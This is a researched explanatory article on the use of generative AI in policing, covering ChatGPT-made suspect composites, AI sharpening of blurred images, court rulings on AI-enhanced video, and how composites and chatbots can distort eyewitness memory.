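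The department's other evidence is its trial on old cases. Bonasera and the deputy chief gave ChatGPT sketches of suspects whom police had already arrested, and found the results "astonishing". Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated 'Mugshots' to Sketch Crime Suspects* says that police had matched these drawings to real suspects, so they may have been better than average. Bonasera and the deputy chief also knew what each suspect looked like. Scott and colleagues cite research showing that believing someone guilty can make a composite seem more like them. A fairer trial would follow the laboratory procedure of showing the drawing to one group of people who know the target and the ChatGPT version to another, then counting the right and wrong names.

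### The argument over realism

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times, "One good thing about a sketch is it's sketchy." Viewers can see from its roughness that the police have only an approximate idea of the face. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union was more worried about an image with six subtle differences that together make it a different man than about obviously wrong images, which people would notice. In WKAR's *Forensic artist says AI can't replace much of what she does* (2025), Alyson Sieminski, a forensic artist with the Michigan state police, says that AI images are "meant to be more aesthetically pleasing", not accurate.

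Bonasera concedes that a drawing leaves more doubt about unknown details, but replies that the witness approves every image. This is the department's strongest argument, because people's ability to recognise a face fades less than their ability to describe it. A witness who couldn't describe a chin may still notice that the one on the screen is wrong. Holistic systems also rely on recognition.

A witness's approval of a generated face doesn't confirm features the witness never took in. A witness who doesn't remember the man's chin has no reason to object to any ordinary chin, and "that's the guy" applies to the face as a whole. Looking at the picture may also change the memory the witness is checking it against. A department could reasonably treat approval as a check on the features the witness remembers, and should ask which ones those are.

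Feature systems have long used photographs of real eyes and noses, so realism isn't new. The more important difference is in testing. Researchers have measured how often people recognise an EvoFIT or PRO-fit face, while Goodyear began using its method on the basis of its own informal trial. A photographic finish is also a poor guide to how much information a picture is based on. In a demonstration for Clark's television report, children in an elementary-school art class drew the reporter, and the software made a lifelike picture from that drawing too.

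Some Canadian police forces have used image models to depict unidentified dead people, working from the body instead of a witness's description. Taproot Edmonton's *Police use of AI to create photo of dead woman 'complicated'* (2025) describes such images in Edmonton and Calgary. A body usually gives far more information about the face than a witness's memory does, although it may not show how the person looked when alive.

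### Race, age and build when nobody mentioned them

A written appeal can omit the suspect's race, but a colour picture has to show some shade of skin. It also has to show an eye colour, which a pencil drawing doesn't. If the first ChatGPT version has blue eyes and the witness never mentioned them, the model added the blue. Similarly, a witness may say "16 to 20" or "fairly slim", but the face in the picture has one apparent age and one width.

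Critics of Forensic Sketch AI-rtist warned that image models could add to the racial and gender biases already in witness descriptions. The size of the effect depends on the model's defaults, which vary between models and change with updates. For example, suppose 70% of the men who could have committed a crime belong to group A and 30% to group B, each man is equally likely to be the offender, and the witness said nothing about race. A model that always draws a man from group A will get the offender's group wrong 30% of the time. A model that draws each group in proportion to its share of these men will get it wrong 42% of the time. One that always draws group B, perhaps because its training data link that group with crime, will get it wrong 70% of the time.

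Even the default with the fewest errors points the public to the wrong group whenever the offender belongs to group B. The worst default does the most damage to innocent people in group B, because it directs suspicion at them in every case. Varying the race between images doesn't solve this for a police appeal, which normally shows a single face. A wrong guess about ancestry may also make the hair, nose and mouth wrong, because models generate features that go together.

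Witnesses can correct such a guess if they remember the person's skin colour, and many will. The danger is greatest when the light was poor or a hood or mask hid most of the face. In those cases the operator should ask about race, age and build before generating anything, and shouldn't generate a colour image if the witness doesn't know. Frowd and colleagues' combined analysis excluded targets who weren't white, so it is unclear how well the naming rates above apply to other groups.

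### Using the picture to find a name

Some police departments have used composites to search photograph databases. Face-recognition software turns a face into a set of numbers and looks for photographs with similar numbers. By 2019, at least six US departments allowed officers to use a sketch as the *probe*, the image that the software tries to match.

Face recognition programs did poorly in tests at matching sketches and composites to photographs. In 2013, Klum, Han and colleagues searched 10,000 images with a commercial program that returned 200 candidates each time. The right person was among them for 4.1% of artists' sketches and 6.7% of software composites, while picking 200 images at random would have succeeded 2% of the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2014 that the best program it tested put the right person in the top 50, out of 640,000 mugshots,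 for about 27% of sketches. However, the artists had drawn those sketches from the photographs themselves, not from a witness's memory. Face recognition has improved greatly since, but a better program is still limited by the information in the composite.

A photorealistic composite may make it more tempting to run a facial recognition search, because it looks like the images the software was built for. The software will measure a jaw that the generator invented as exactly as one that the witness remembered. An analyst who reviews the candidates can't correct for this, because the composite is the only picture of the offender. Wessler told Phoenix New Times that searching with sketches creates "a real high likelihood of false identification".

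Resemblance to a composite is weak evidence even without face recognition. If a city has 100,000 men of roughly the right age, and one in 1,000 looks enough like the picture for somebody to call the police, then about 100 men fit and at most one of them is the offender. If detectives put one of the 100 in a lineup, he is there because he looks like the picture the witness helped to make, so the witness picking him is weaker evidence than it seems.

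A composite helped lead to the wrongful conviction of Kirk Bloodsworth. After someone raped and murdered a nine-year-old girl in Maryland in 1984, police publicised a composite, and an anonymous caller gave them Bloodsworth's name. Five witnesses later placed him near the scene or with the girl, which seemed to confirm that police had the right man. A jury convicted him in 1985, and he was sentenced to death. After an appeal, a second jury convicted him again. He spent almost nine years in prison before DNA testing cleared him in 1993. Ten years later, a DNA match identified another man, who pleaded guilty.

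In EvoFIT's first criminal case, by contrast, the composite led police to independent evidence. In 2007 an 11-year-old girl in Blackpool, England, made a composite of a teenager who had attacked her, and two people in the park where the attack happened named him. Police then found her stolen property at his home. That property would have counted against him whatever the composite looked like, and investigators need evidence of this kind before they rely on a name from an appeal.

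### What a department can publish

A text-only appeal is the easiest way to avoid false specificity. Police can give an age range, state that the witness didn't see the suspect's hair, and leave out the nose. This format also produced the best accuracy in Scott and colleagues' experiment. But people may not read it, and a list of ordinary features may not remind them of anyone.

A rough sketch attracts more attention and looks uncertain, but people name the right person from sketches less often than from EvoFIT composites. A department that wants a picture therefore has good reason to prefer a holistic system such as EvoFIT, if it has a trained operator and follows the tested procedure. It can publish the witness's description alongside the picture to show which features the witness reported.

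Showing several versions of a face can make clear that a feature is uncertain. When police in Wales were looking for a murder suspect on the run, Frowd and colleagues made alternative versions of his composite for officers. When he was arrested a month later, he had a beard much like the one in one version. An operator should choose the differences deliberately, because an image model asked for four faces may fill in the uncertain feature the same way in all four. But covering every combination of three uncertain features with two options each takes eight faces, and each extra face will resemble more innocent people.

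A single photorealistic image probably attracts the most attention, but the evidence from Goodyear doesn't show that it helps police find more offenders. A department that uses one should keep the artist's original drawing, every version of the image and every instruction it gave the model. If the case reaches court, those records may be the only way to tell whether a detail such as a moustache came from the witness or from ChatGPT.

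## Sharpening blurred images of people and things

Cameras sometimes record an offender's face too small or blurred to see clearly. *Super-resolution* software turns such an image into a larger, sharper one by estimating the missing detail.

### Many sharp images shrink to the same blur

Shrinking a photograph discards information. A program that halves its width and height may replace each block of four pixels with one pixel of their average brightness. Brightness is usually a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If the average is exactly 100, about 8.75 million different sets of four values could have produced it. The block might have been plain grey or contained a sharp edge, such as the rim of a pair of glasses.

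Larger enlargements leave far more of the output undetermined by the input. *PULSE* (2020) describes a program that can turn a face of 16×16 pixels into one of 1024×1024. Each input pixel becomes a block of 4,096 output pixels, and determines only the average of that block. Most ways of filling the blocks would not look like a face, but a great many different faces would still match the input.

PULSE finds one of them by searching. It uses a face generator, G, which turns a list of numbers, z, into a sharp face. The program starts with a random z, generates the face, shrinks it and compares the result with the blurred input. It then adjusts z to reduce the difference, and repeats this until

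shrink(G(z)) ≈ blurred input

A different starting point can lead to a different face. Many other programs instead learn to restore images by training on sharp photographs paired with degraded copies, but the user still receives one of many possible results.

In 2020, someone gave PULSE a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man's face. The result could still pass PULSE's test, because a white man's face in suitable lighting can shrink to almost the same pixels. The generator probably produced white faces more readily, so the search was more likely to end at one. A current model might do better with Obama because its training data includes thousands of photographs of him, but that would not help with an unknown suspect.

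### Recorded detail and generated detail

Some kinds of enhancement use only what the camera recorded. Suppose the letters on a number plate have a brightness of 110 and the background 120. An analyst can stretch the brightness range 100–130 to fill 0–255, which increases the difference between letters and background from 10 to 85. The same formula applies to every pixel, so another analyst can repeat the work and get the same result.

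Averaging video frames also uses recorded information. If 16 frames show the same stationary plate and each has independent random noise, averaging them cuts the noise to a quarter of its level in a single frame, because noise falls with the square root of the number of frames. Small camera movements help too, since each frame then samples slightly different points on the plate. Combining the frames can reveal real detail that no single frame shows.

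A generative model starts from the recording too, but adds detail it learned from other images. If each of the last two characters on a blurred number plate could be 3, 8 or B, the model may show only one sharp plate. An analyst could instead list all nine possibilities, and police could check which belong to a car of the right make and colour. A blurred face could match too many faces to list this way.

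### Why more natural can mean less accurate

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that there is a limit to how natural and how accurate restored images can be at the same time. Let X be the original image and X̂ the restored one. *Distortion* is the average difference between the two, by whatever measure the researcher chooses. Naturalness depends on a different comparison, between the whole range of real images and the whole range of restored ones. If the two ranges have the same statistics, nobody can tell restored images from real ones by their looks. The best possible result is

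P(D) = smallest gap between the two ranges, for any method with average distortion of at most D

A restoration method that has reached this limit can become more natural only by accepting more distortion.

For example, suppose a pixel was originally either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability, and the blur gives no clue which. A program that always answers mid-grey (0.5) has an average squared error of 0.25, but its pictures look wrong because no original pixel was grey. A program that picks black or white at random makes better-looking pictures because its pixels are just like the real ones. But it is off by 1 half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice that of the grey program.

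The theorem is about averages over many images, so a particular restored face may happen to be right. It matters only when more than one original could have produced the degraded image, since otherwise a program could restore the original perfectly. The result holds for any measure of distortion. Blau and Michaeli also show that the curve is convex, provided the measure of the gap between the two ranges has a standard mathematical property (convexity in its second argument). Near the low-distortion end, a small gain in accuracy therefore means a large loss of naturalness.

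Making an image sharper doesn't always make it less accurate, because a poor program can improve in both respects before it reaches the limit. The conflict is also milder for distortion measures that capture similarity of meaning instead of comparing pixels. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) cites Blau and Michaeli's proof that no measure can remove the conflict altogether for all data.

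The trade-off may affect a picture before anyone tries to enhance it. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a version for compression that also limits how much information the stored file can hold. Software that stores very little but still displays a crisp picture may have to generate some of the detail, so even an "original" could be partly generated.

### Whether the face still belongs to the same person

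Developers of face restoration software acknowledge this problem. *FaceMe* (2025) found that earlier programs either left visible flaws or produced high-quality faces that no longer matched the person. *IQPFR* (2025) states that no method, including its own, can preserve identity perfectly, and that the resulting changes to the face will mislead anyone who uses the restored image to recognise someone.

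Researchers usually use face-recognition software to measure whether a restored face still looks like the same person. In one test, *LAFR* (2025) counts a restored face as a match if its similarity to the true face is above 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. This can detect a restored face that is clean and attractive but looks like somebody else, which ordinary image-quality scores miss. But the test uses only pairs that should match, so it doesn't show how often a restored face would also match a stranger, which police would need to know too.

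The results depend heavily on how bad the input is. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) reports that when faces were almost unrecognisable, nearly every rival method produced a visibly different person in most cases, though this is the developers' own judgement of their competitors. Their method, like some of the rivals, also draws on another photograph of the same person, and the developers attribute their better results to how well their method uses it.

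*IConFace* (2026) also uses such reference photographs, and tested whether specific marks such as moles were preserved. It preserved 160 of 167 distinctive traits (95.8%), compared with 92.2% for the next-best method. It lost the other seven even though the test was favourable, since human checkers had limited it to traits visible in both the true image and at least one reference photograph.

Reference photographs are useful for repairing a family album, but police looking for an unknown man don't have any of him. If they already suspect someone and give the program his photographs, the restored face will look like him partly for that reason. The worse the recording is, the more of the face has to come from the photographs, so the resemblance is weaker evidence that he is the man in the recording.

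### Suspects, the dead and the news

The Martin County Sheriff's Office in North Carolina posted an AI-altered image online to help identify people connected to a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway. It later took the image down, and Sheriff Drew Robinson then announced that the office would stop using AI to enhance photographs of suspects, as Weston (2026) reported on 16 September in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*.

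After an armed robbery in November 2025, police in Fayetteville released photographs and admitted that the images were poor. Fayetteville Police Department's *Detectives Seek Public's Assistance Identifying Robbery Suspects* says that the suspect's face is not visible. It lists details that someone could still recognise, including blue shoes and a dark four-door SUV with black rims and a roof rack, and does not include an invented face.

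Coroners are in a better position because they have the body. On 7 July 2026, Sacramento County's *Coroner Needs Your Help with John Doe Identification* asked the public to help identify a man who had died in February after a cardiac arrest at a homeless shelter. His fingerprints had not identified him. The coroner's office used AI to combine a human-made sketch with photographs taken after death. Staff could compare the result with his shoulder-length hair, brown eyes and well-preserved teeth, and they knew he had no tattoos or notable scars. The model still had to supply some details, such as how his face looked when he was awake.

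The county has used the same method at least once more. Sacramento County's *Young African American woman* describes a tattoo near the woman's right eye that resembles a sun or star with a moon beneath it. Relatives might recognise her from the tattoo alone, so the written description is a useful safeguard if the model redraws it badly. Text can also contain mistakes, as in Sacramento County Coroner's Office's *Case# 26-00572*, which lists the man's height as 151 pounds and his weight as 5 feet 8 inches. Readers can easily spot that swap, but they wouldn't notice if the model made his mouth slightly too wide unless they had seen him.

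Members of the public also use AI to "enhance" images in the news, usually with no way to check the result. In September 2025, the FBI released blurred photographs of a man it wanted to identify after the killing of Charlie Kirk, and social media users replied with AI-sharpened versions that differed from one another. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, people used AI to "unmask" the agent. The mask hid much of the agent's face, so the model had to invent that part. Posts then named men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

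### Enhancement as a lead

The case for enhancing a suspect's photograph is that a lead doesn't have to be proof. The offender's neighbour may not recognise a blurred face of a few hundred pixels, but a sharper one might remind them of someone. Police can then check that person against phone records, fingerprints or the original recording.

Forensic analysts object that the enhanced picture adds no evidence. If Y is the blurred recording and X̂ is what the software makes from it, then

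P(true face | Y and X̂) = P(true face | Y)

for an ideal observer, since everything in X̂ came either from Y or from images of other people. The equation doesn't rule out a benefit to real observers, who may be bad at reading a blur. However, they can't separate the help from the invention.

Tests of face restoration measure how closely the output resembles the true face, so they don't show whether acquaintances would name the right person from it. Researchers could find out by running the kind of naming experiment they use for facial composites, comparing the blurred image, a contrast-adjusted version and the AI version. Until somebody shows that the AI version does better, a police department has little reason to publish one. If it publishes one anyway, it should show the original beside it.

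### Enhanced images in court

In *State v. Puloka*, a Washington court refused to admit an AI-enhanced video in the trial of a man facing three murder charges over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a smartphone, and the ten-second original was already in evidence, according to Greenberg Traurig. The defence also wanted jurors to see an enhanced version because its expert considered the original blurred and low in resolution. The risk of invented detail can therefore come from the defence as well as the prosecution.

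The expert had used a commercial Topaz Labs program popular in film-making. According to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*, the judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the program, so film-makers' approval was not enough. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the judge's concern about "a confusion of the issues and a muddling of eyewitness testimony".

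The decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts, and it leaves room for tools that forensic analysts come to accept. Newman (2024) reports in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but expected that courts might eventually admit similar technology. The main obstacle is a lack of validation. Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that most consumer enhancement tools have not been validated for forensic use.

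US federal courts have no special rule for AI output. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button". *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a proposed Rule 707 to close that gap. The rule would apply similar requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

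The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 after public comment. Some commenters saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether the inputs are sufficient to ensure a valid output, which is the right question about a blurred photograph, and whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances. But the draft does not mention enhanced images, and a party might argue that a sharpened picture is an illustration rather than an expert opinion.

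The rule may never take effect. The committee chose further study over a new round of public comment, and in June 2026 its parent committee also declined to act, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if officials adopt the rule, it would govern evidence at trial, not the pictures that police post online to find a suspect.

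## Whether building or seeing a composite changes what a witness remembers

When police publish a composite of a suspect, other witnesses to the crime may see it and later have to say whether the offender is in a lineup, a set of faces that includes the suspect's. Psychologists distinguish the effects of *construction* on the witness who builds a composite from the effects of *exposure* on another witness who sees it.

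Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021), in *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, cite figures from the Innocence Project, a US group that works to free wrongly convicted people. In 2018 the group reported that 69% of 367 cases involved eyewitness misidentification, and that 27% of those, roughly 68 cases, also involved a composite sketch. These figures don't show that composites altered anyone's memory. Experiments are needed to isolate that effect, because the figures include no comparison with cases in which the witness was right, and because a composite can also cause a wrongful conviction by leading police to an innocent lookalike, as it did with Kirk Bloodsworth.

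### How a composite might interfere

A witness who loses track of where a memory came from (a source-monitoring error) could mistake the remembered composite for the offender's real face. The composite is more recent, and the witness may have looked at it many times, so it can feel more familiar than the real face. The composite might also compete with the original memory, blend with it or replace it. In all these cases, the witness would tend to pick somebody who looks like the composite.

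*Verbal overshadowing* occurs when describing a face makes it harder to recognise later. This matters for composites because building one usually starts with a description. One explanation is that describing a face makes people concentrate on separate features instead of the whole. Dumbell (2008), in *Face composite production effects on witness memory*, notes that the effect has appeared even when people described a different face. But the effect seems to be brief. An earlier analysis of many experiments found harm only when people were tested within 30 minutes of giving the description, and after longer delays describing the face seemed to help. Police therefore have little reason to avoid taking descriptions.

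A witness may also remember the face as well as before but become more cautious. Building a composite is difficult, which may make people doubt their memory. They would then reject more lineups, reducing both correct and mistaken identifications. To test for this, researchers can ask people who chose nobody to choose anyway. If most of them then pick the right face, they still remember it.

### A striking result

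*Building face composites can harm lineup identification performance* (Wells, Charman and Olson, 2005) reports an experiment with 150 participants and 50 different faces. Each participant studied a photograph for three minutes while rating the person on ten traits, such as intelligence and kindness, and then wrote a description. A third built a composite with a feature system called FACES, a third looked at a composite one of the builders had made, and the rest went home. Two days later, everyone looked at six photographs, one of which showed the person they had studied.

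| Group | Picked the right face | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|
| No composite | 84% | 10% |
| Saw someone else's composite | 44% | 50% |
| Built a composite | 10% | 58% |

Verbal overshadowing can't explain these differences, because all three groups wrote descriptions. Reluctance to choose explains part of them. Kempen (2009), who tried to replicate the experiment in the thesis *'It's the Thought that Counts'*, reports that when the researchers required a choice, 82% of the viewers chose correctly but only 30% of the builders did. Random guessing would give about 17%. Seeing a composite therefore seems mainly to have made people reluctant to choose, whereas building one seems to have left most builders unable to recognise the face.

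In a second experiment, which used a film, 18% of the people who built a composite picked the right person, compared with 60% of the control group. The difference was smaller than in the first experiment but still large.

### What other construction studies found

Tredoux and colleagues combined 23 studies of building composites, with 2,276 participants and 56 results. They used odds ratios to compare builders with people who had built nothing. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't, so an 84% chance is odds of 5.25 and a 10% chance is odds of 0.11. An odds ratio of 1 means building a composite made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means builders were less likely to do what was being measured. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

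| What participants did | Results | Odds ratio, all studies | Odds ratio without Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right person | 23 | 0.67 (0.41 to 1.11) | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
| Picked a wrong person when the right one was there | 21 | 0.96 (0.62 to 1.49) | 0.71 (0.51 to 1.00) |
| Picked anyone when the right person was absent | 12 | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.28) | not calculated |

When all the studies were included, none of the results was statistically significant. When Wells and colleagues' experiments were left out, the only significant result, and barely so, was that people who built a composite picked fewer wrong faces.

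Across the studies, about 66% of people who had not built a composite picked the right person. At that rate, the interval without Wells and colleagues' experiments corresponds to between 59% and 73% of builders picking correctly, and the interval with them corresponds to between 44% and 68%. A fall to 10% is clearly not the usual result, but building a composite could still reduce accuracy moderately.

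Tredoux and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the one team that found dramatic harm. Eight statistical tests marked the team's two results as outliers, and in a close replication with the same three-minute viewing time, 98% of builders and 100% of controls picked the right face. The replication's task was too easy to reveal a small effect, but it should have revealed one as large as the original. Tredoux and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

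The studies also differ from police work in important ways. In half of the experiments, participants started the composite within about eight minutes of seeing the face, far sooner than real witnesses do. Students often operated the software themselves with little training, and few researchers measured how good the composites were. No experiment reproduced the distress of a crime victim. In one field study, police officers described witnesses crying uncontrollably while trying to build a face.

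### From the laboratory to police policy

The finding of harm spread quickly. *Facial Composite Production by Eyewitnesses* (2007), a review article, concluded that producing a composite "appears to harm" later recognition. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Model Policy and Procedure for Eyewitness Identification* compares a witness's memory to trace evidence, which careless handling can contaminate. Tredoux and colleagues quote a 2009 version of the policy as saying that making a composite "can damage an eyewitness's ability to identify the true perpetrator". But in the later meta-analysis, only the experiments by Wells and colleagues showed significant harm.

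New Jersey's highest court was more careful in *State v. Larry R. Henderson* (2011). It reviewed eyewitness research at length and accepted much of it, but declined to make a finding on the effect of making a composite "without more accepted research" (quoted in Tredoux and colleagues). The results were inconsistent at the time, and the later meta-analysis supports the court's caution.

The Portage Police Department in Wisconsin still gives its officers a version of the warning. Its *Eyewitness Identification* (2024) tells them to use composites cautiously because they might taint a witness's memory. It warns, for example, that a witness might identify an innocent man because he resembles an inaccurate composite. The meta-analysis doesn't rule this out, because most of the studies did not record separately how often witnesses picked a designated innocent suspect. A witness who built a composite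 and does well in an ordinary lineup might still pick an innocent man who looks like the composite.

### What happens to other witnesses

Researchers have studied exposure to composites less than building them, but the evidence that exposure does harm is stronger. Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020), in *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, found only ten experiments. They abandoned a planned meta-analysis because several papers left out the averages or group sizes they needed, and the original data no longer existed. Some papers had also combined participants who saw no composite with those who saw a good one.

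The clearest results come from Jenkins and Davies (1985). In their first experiment, 97 people watched a film of a classroom intruder. Some then saw an accurate composite, some saw one with the wrong hair or an added moustache, and some saw none. Everyone then filled in a checklist about the man's face. People who had seen a misleading composite reported its false details, such as a moustache or curly hair, but the others did not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 210 people and films of shoplifting, whether they saw the composite after 20 minutes, two days or a week.

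The second experiment also included a lineup of 12 faces, three of which had the misleading features. The table shows the results alongside those of later experiments by Gibling (formerly Jenkins) and Davies, and by Franzen and Sporer. In each cell, the first figure is for people who saw no composite or an accurate one, and the second is for people who saw a misleading one.

| Experiment | Picked the offender | Picked a lookalike of the misleading composite |
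|---|---|---|
| Jenkins and Davies, 1985 | 40% / 12% | 0% / 41% |
| Gibling and Davies, 1988 | 48% / 33% | 0% / 23% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, very similar faces | 39% / 56% | 2% / 12% |
| Franzen and Sporer, 1994, more varied faces | 49% / 50% | 5% / 13% |

The offender was present in all these lineups. Franzen and Sporer also tested lineups without him, which matter more for wrongful convictions. The share of witnesses who picked the innocent person resembling the composite rose from 2% to 16% when the faces were very similar, and from 12% to 40% when they were more varied. These experiments were small, with 75 and 89 witnesses viewing the lineups without the offender. Still, source confusion or a competing memory would produce such increases, while greater caution would not.

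Not every experiment found harm. Dekle (2006) detected no significant effect on lineup choices, even from a composite that resembled the wrong person. Witnesses generally performed about as well with an accurate composite as with none. Sporer and colleagues report that in the study by Wells and colleagues, better composites went with more correct identifications, but this may be because distinctive faces are easier both to build and to recognise. A good composite may refresh a witness's memory, but police can't count on this because they don't know whether a composite is good until they find the offender.

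In Kempen's experiment with 124 students, 65% of those who saw no composite picked the right person, compared with 44% of those who built one and 37% of those who viewed one. After a correction for unfair lineups, only the viewers did significantly worse than the controls. Kempen concluded that the harm comes from seeing a composite rather than building one, whereas Wells and colleagues found that builders did worse than viewers.

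Exposure to a composite may also make a witness's confidence a weaker guide to accuracy. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.59 among people who saw no composite and 0.12 among those who viewed one, where 0 means no relationship. Franzen and Sporer's two experiments gave inconsistent results on this point.

Witnesses can pick up false details from words as well as pictures. The *Henderson* court described an experiment in which students watched a film and then read what they believed was another witness's account. Of those whose account contained false details, such as wavy hair, 34% later included one in their own description, compared with 5% of those who read an accurate account. When the account mentioned a moustache that the man didn't have, 69% later picked out someone with a moustache, compared with 13% of the control group. Withholding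 an AI image therefore won't protect a witness who hears its details from someone else.

### Would a photorealistic face be worse?

No published experiment appears to have tested how a lifelike composite from a current image model affects a witness's later lineup choice. The exposure studies and most of the construction studies used older systems, and Sporer and colleagues found no exposure study that used even a holistic system such as EvoFIT.

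Tredoux and colleagues suggest that building a composite may do little harm to memory partly because most of the composites did not look like real faces. A witness can easily tell a crude composite from a person, and misinformation has less effect when people notice that it differs from what they saw. An AI image could remove this protection. Three earlier studies used a face made with composite software as the "offender", so the original and the witness's composite were the same kind of image. All three found that memory of the composite interfered with memory of the original.

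Dumbell applies the argument about invented detail to memory. A sketch artist's realistic drawing has to include details the witness doesn't remember, and some of them will probably be wrong. Witnesses who draw the face themselves can leave those details out.

If this argument is right, more detailed images should do more harm. The harm should be greatest for features the witness never noticed, because the witness has no memory to check them against, and blurring those features should reduce it. Some older results fit the first prediction. In one experiment, 78% of people who had drawn the face themselves recognised it, against 66% of those who had not. Another team found that people who built a composite did better than controls with a simple system (74% against 60%) but worse with a more detailed one (78% against 94% in one test). However, none of these differences was statistically significant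 in Tredoux and colleagues' analysis, and the test of the more detailed system had only 36 participants.

Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology*, came closer to testing the effect of realism. They showed 245 people a film of a theft. About two days later, some built a face with E-FIT, an older feature system that produces rather coarse grey images, and others used EFIT-V, a holistic system that produces images much more like photographs. A third group only wrote a description. About 20 days after that, everyone looked at a lineup of nine faces.

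Neither EFIT-V nor the feature-based system made a significant difference to lineup decisions. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the one Wells and colleagues reported, but could have missed a small one. The opposing predictions were that EFIT-V might do less harm, because choosing between whole faces is more natural than assembling features, or more harm, because its more realistic images might be easier to confuse with the offender. Judges who knew the offenders rated the EFIT-V faces as better likenesses (5.0 out of 10, against 4.1).

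This is moderately reassuring about witnesses who help to make an AI composite, but less so about a procedure like Goodyear's, in which the witness watches a lifelike face change with each instruction to ChatGPT. Sporer and colleagues suggest that seeing many increasingly similar faces might interfere with the original memory.

The risk is probably greater for other witnesses. Crude composites have already led people to remember moustaches that weren't there, and a lifelike composite gives the viewer fewer signs that its details are approximate. A useful experiment would show different groups of witnesses a written description, a rough sketch or an AI image, all based on the same account. The witnesses would then view a lineup that leaves out the offender but includes someone with the image's invented features. Comparing how often each group picked that person would measure the risk directly.

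### Protecting a witness from the picture

Police should record each witness's description before showing them any image. In a follow-up by Davies and Jenkins, people who answered questions about the offender's face before seeing a misleading composite later gave more correct details and fewer wrong ones. Portch and colleagues found that an early description also produces a better composite. The record should include what the witness didn't notice, because describing a face early may not protect the witness's memory of features that the description leaves out or gets wrong. Investigators can also compare the record with the finished composite.

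Neither the witness nor the person making the composite should know outside details of the case, according to *Eyewitness Identification* (Hallman, 2012), a policy for campus police at the University of Wisconsin–Platteville last revised in March 2026. With an image model, that means the operator should not upload a suspect's photograph or add features from another witness's account. Portage Police Department also requires officers to work with each witness separately.

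Before publishing the picture, police should decide which witnesses may see it. They can't stop a witness from seeing a Facebook post, but they can first contact everyone who saw the offender, take their descriptions and ask them to avoid coverage of the case. The witness who built the composite doesn't need a copy to take home, because viewing it repeatedly could strengthen its errors in the witness's memory. If another witness got a good look at the offender and hasn't seen the picture, that person's lineup decision will be more independent evidence.

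Some exposure to composites is unavoidable, so officers should document it before any lineup. Sporer and colleagues recommend asking when and where the witness saw the composite, how often they looked at it, whether they kept a copy and whom they discussed it with. They also recommend asking which parts of the face look right or wrong, and how confident the witness is of recognising the offender. But they note recent evidence that asking about confidence before a lineup can make the witness's later confidence a less reliable indicator of accuracy, so it may be better to ask that question afterward. The *Henderson* court requires New Jersey police to ask whether a witness has discussed the identification with anyone, record what they discussed and disclose it to the defence.

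A witness should not be able to pick the suspect out of a lineup from the composite alone. Sporer and colleagues suggest testing the lineup on people who did not witness the crime, only some of whom have seen the composite. If those who have seen it pick the suspect much more often than the others, a real witness could also pick the suspect without remembering the offender. Police should then replace the other faces in the lineup with ones that resemble the composite about as closely as the suspect does.

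## How chatbots and edited pictures create false memories

Witnesses can also pick up false details from an interviewer's questions or from an altered photograph of something they saw. Chatbots can now ask those questions, and AI tools can alter the photographs. Since 2024, a group at the MIT Media Lab working with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has tested how both affect memory.

### Leading questions and invented childhood events

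The group's methods go back to a 1974 experiment in which Loftus and Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the estimates differed markedly with the verb used in the question, such as "hit", "collided" or "contacted". This doesn't prove that the wording changed people's memories, because someone who is unsure of the speed may simply take a hint from the question.

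In 1995, Loftus and Pickrell tried to create a false memory of a whole event. They gave 24 people descriptions of three real childhood events, supplied by an older relative, and one invented story about getting lost in a shopping mall. After a written survey and two interviews, the researchers judged that six (25%) had a full or partial memory of the invented event.

*Lost in the mall again* (Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland. The interviewers asked open questions but pressed for more, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". The share of people with a false memory rose from 15% in the survey to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. Recall of the real events rose too, from 75% to 87%.

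The 35% figure is based on the researchers' judgement of what participants said. When interviewers asked directly, only 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost, although another 52% believed it had happened. After participants learned that one of the four stories was false, 85% correctly identified it.

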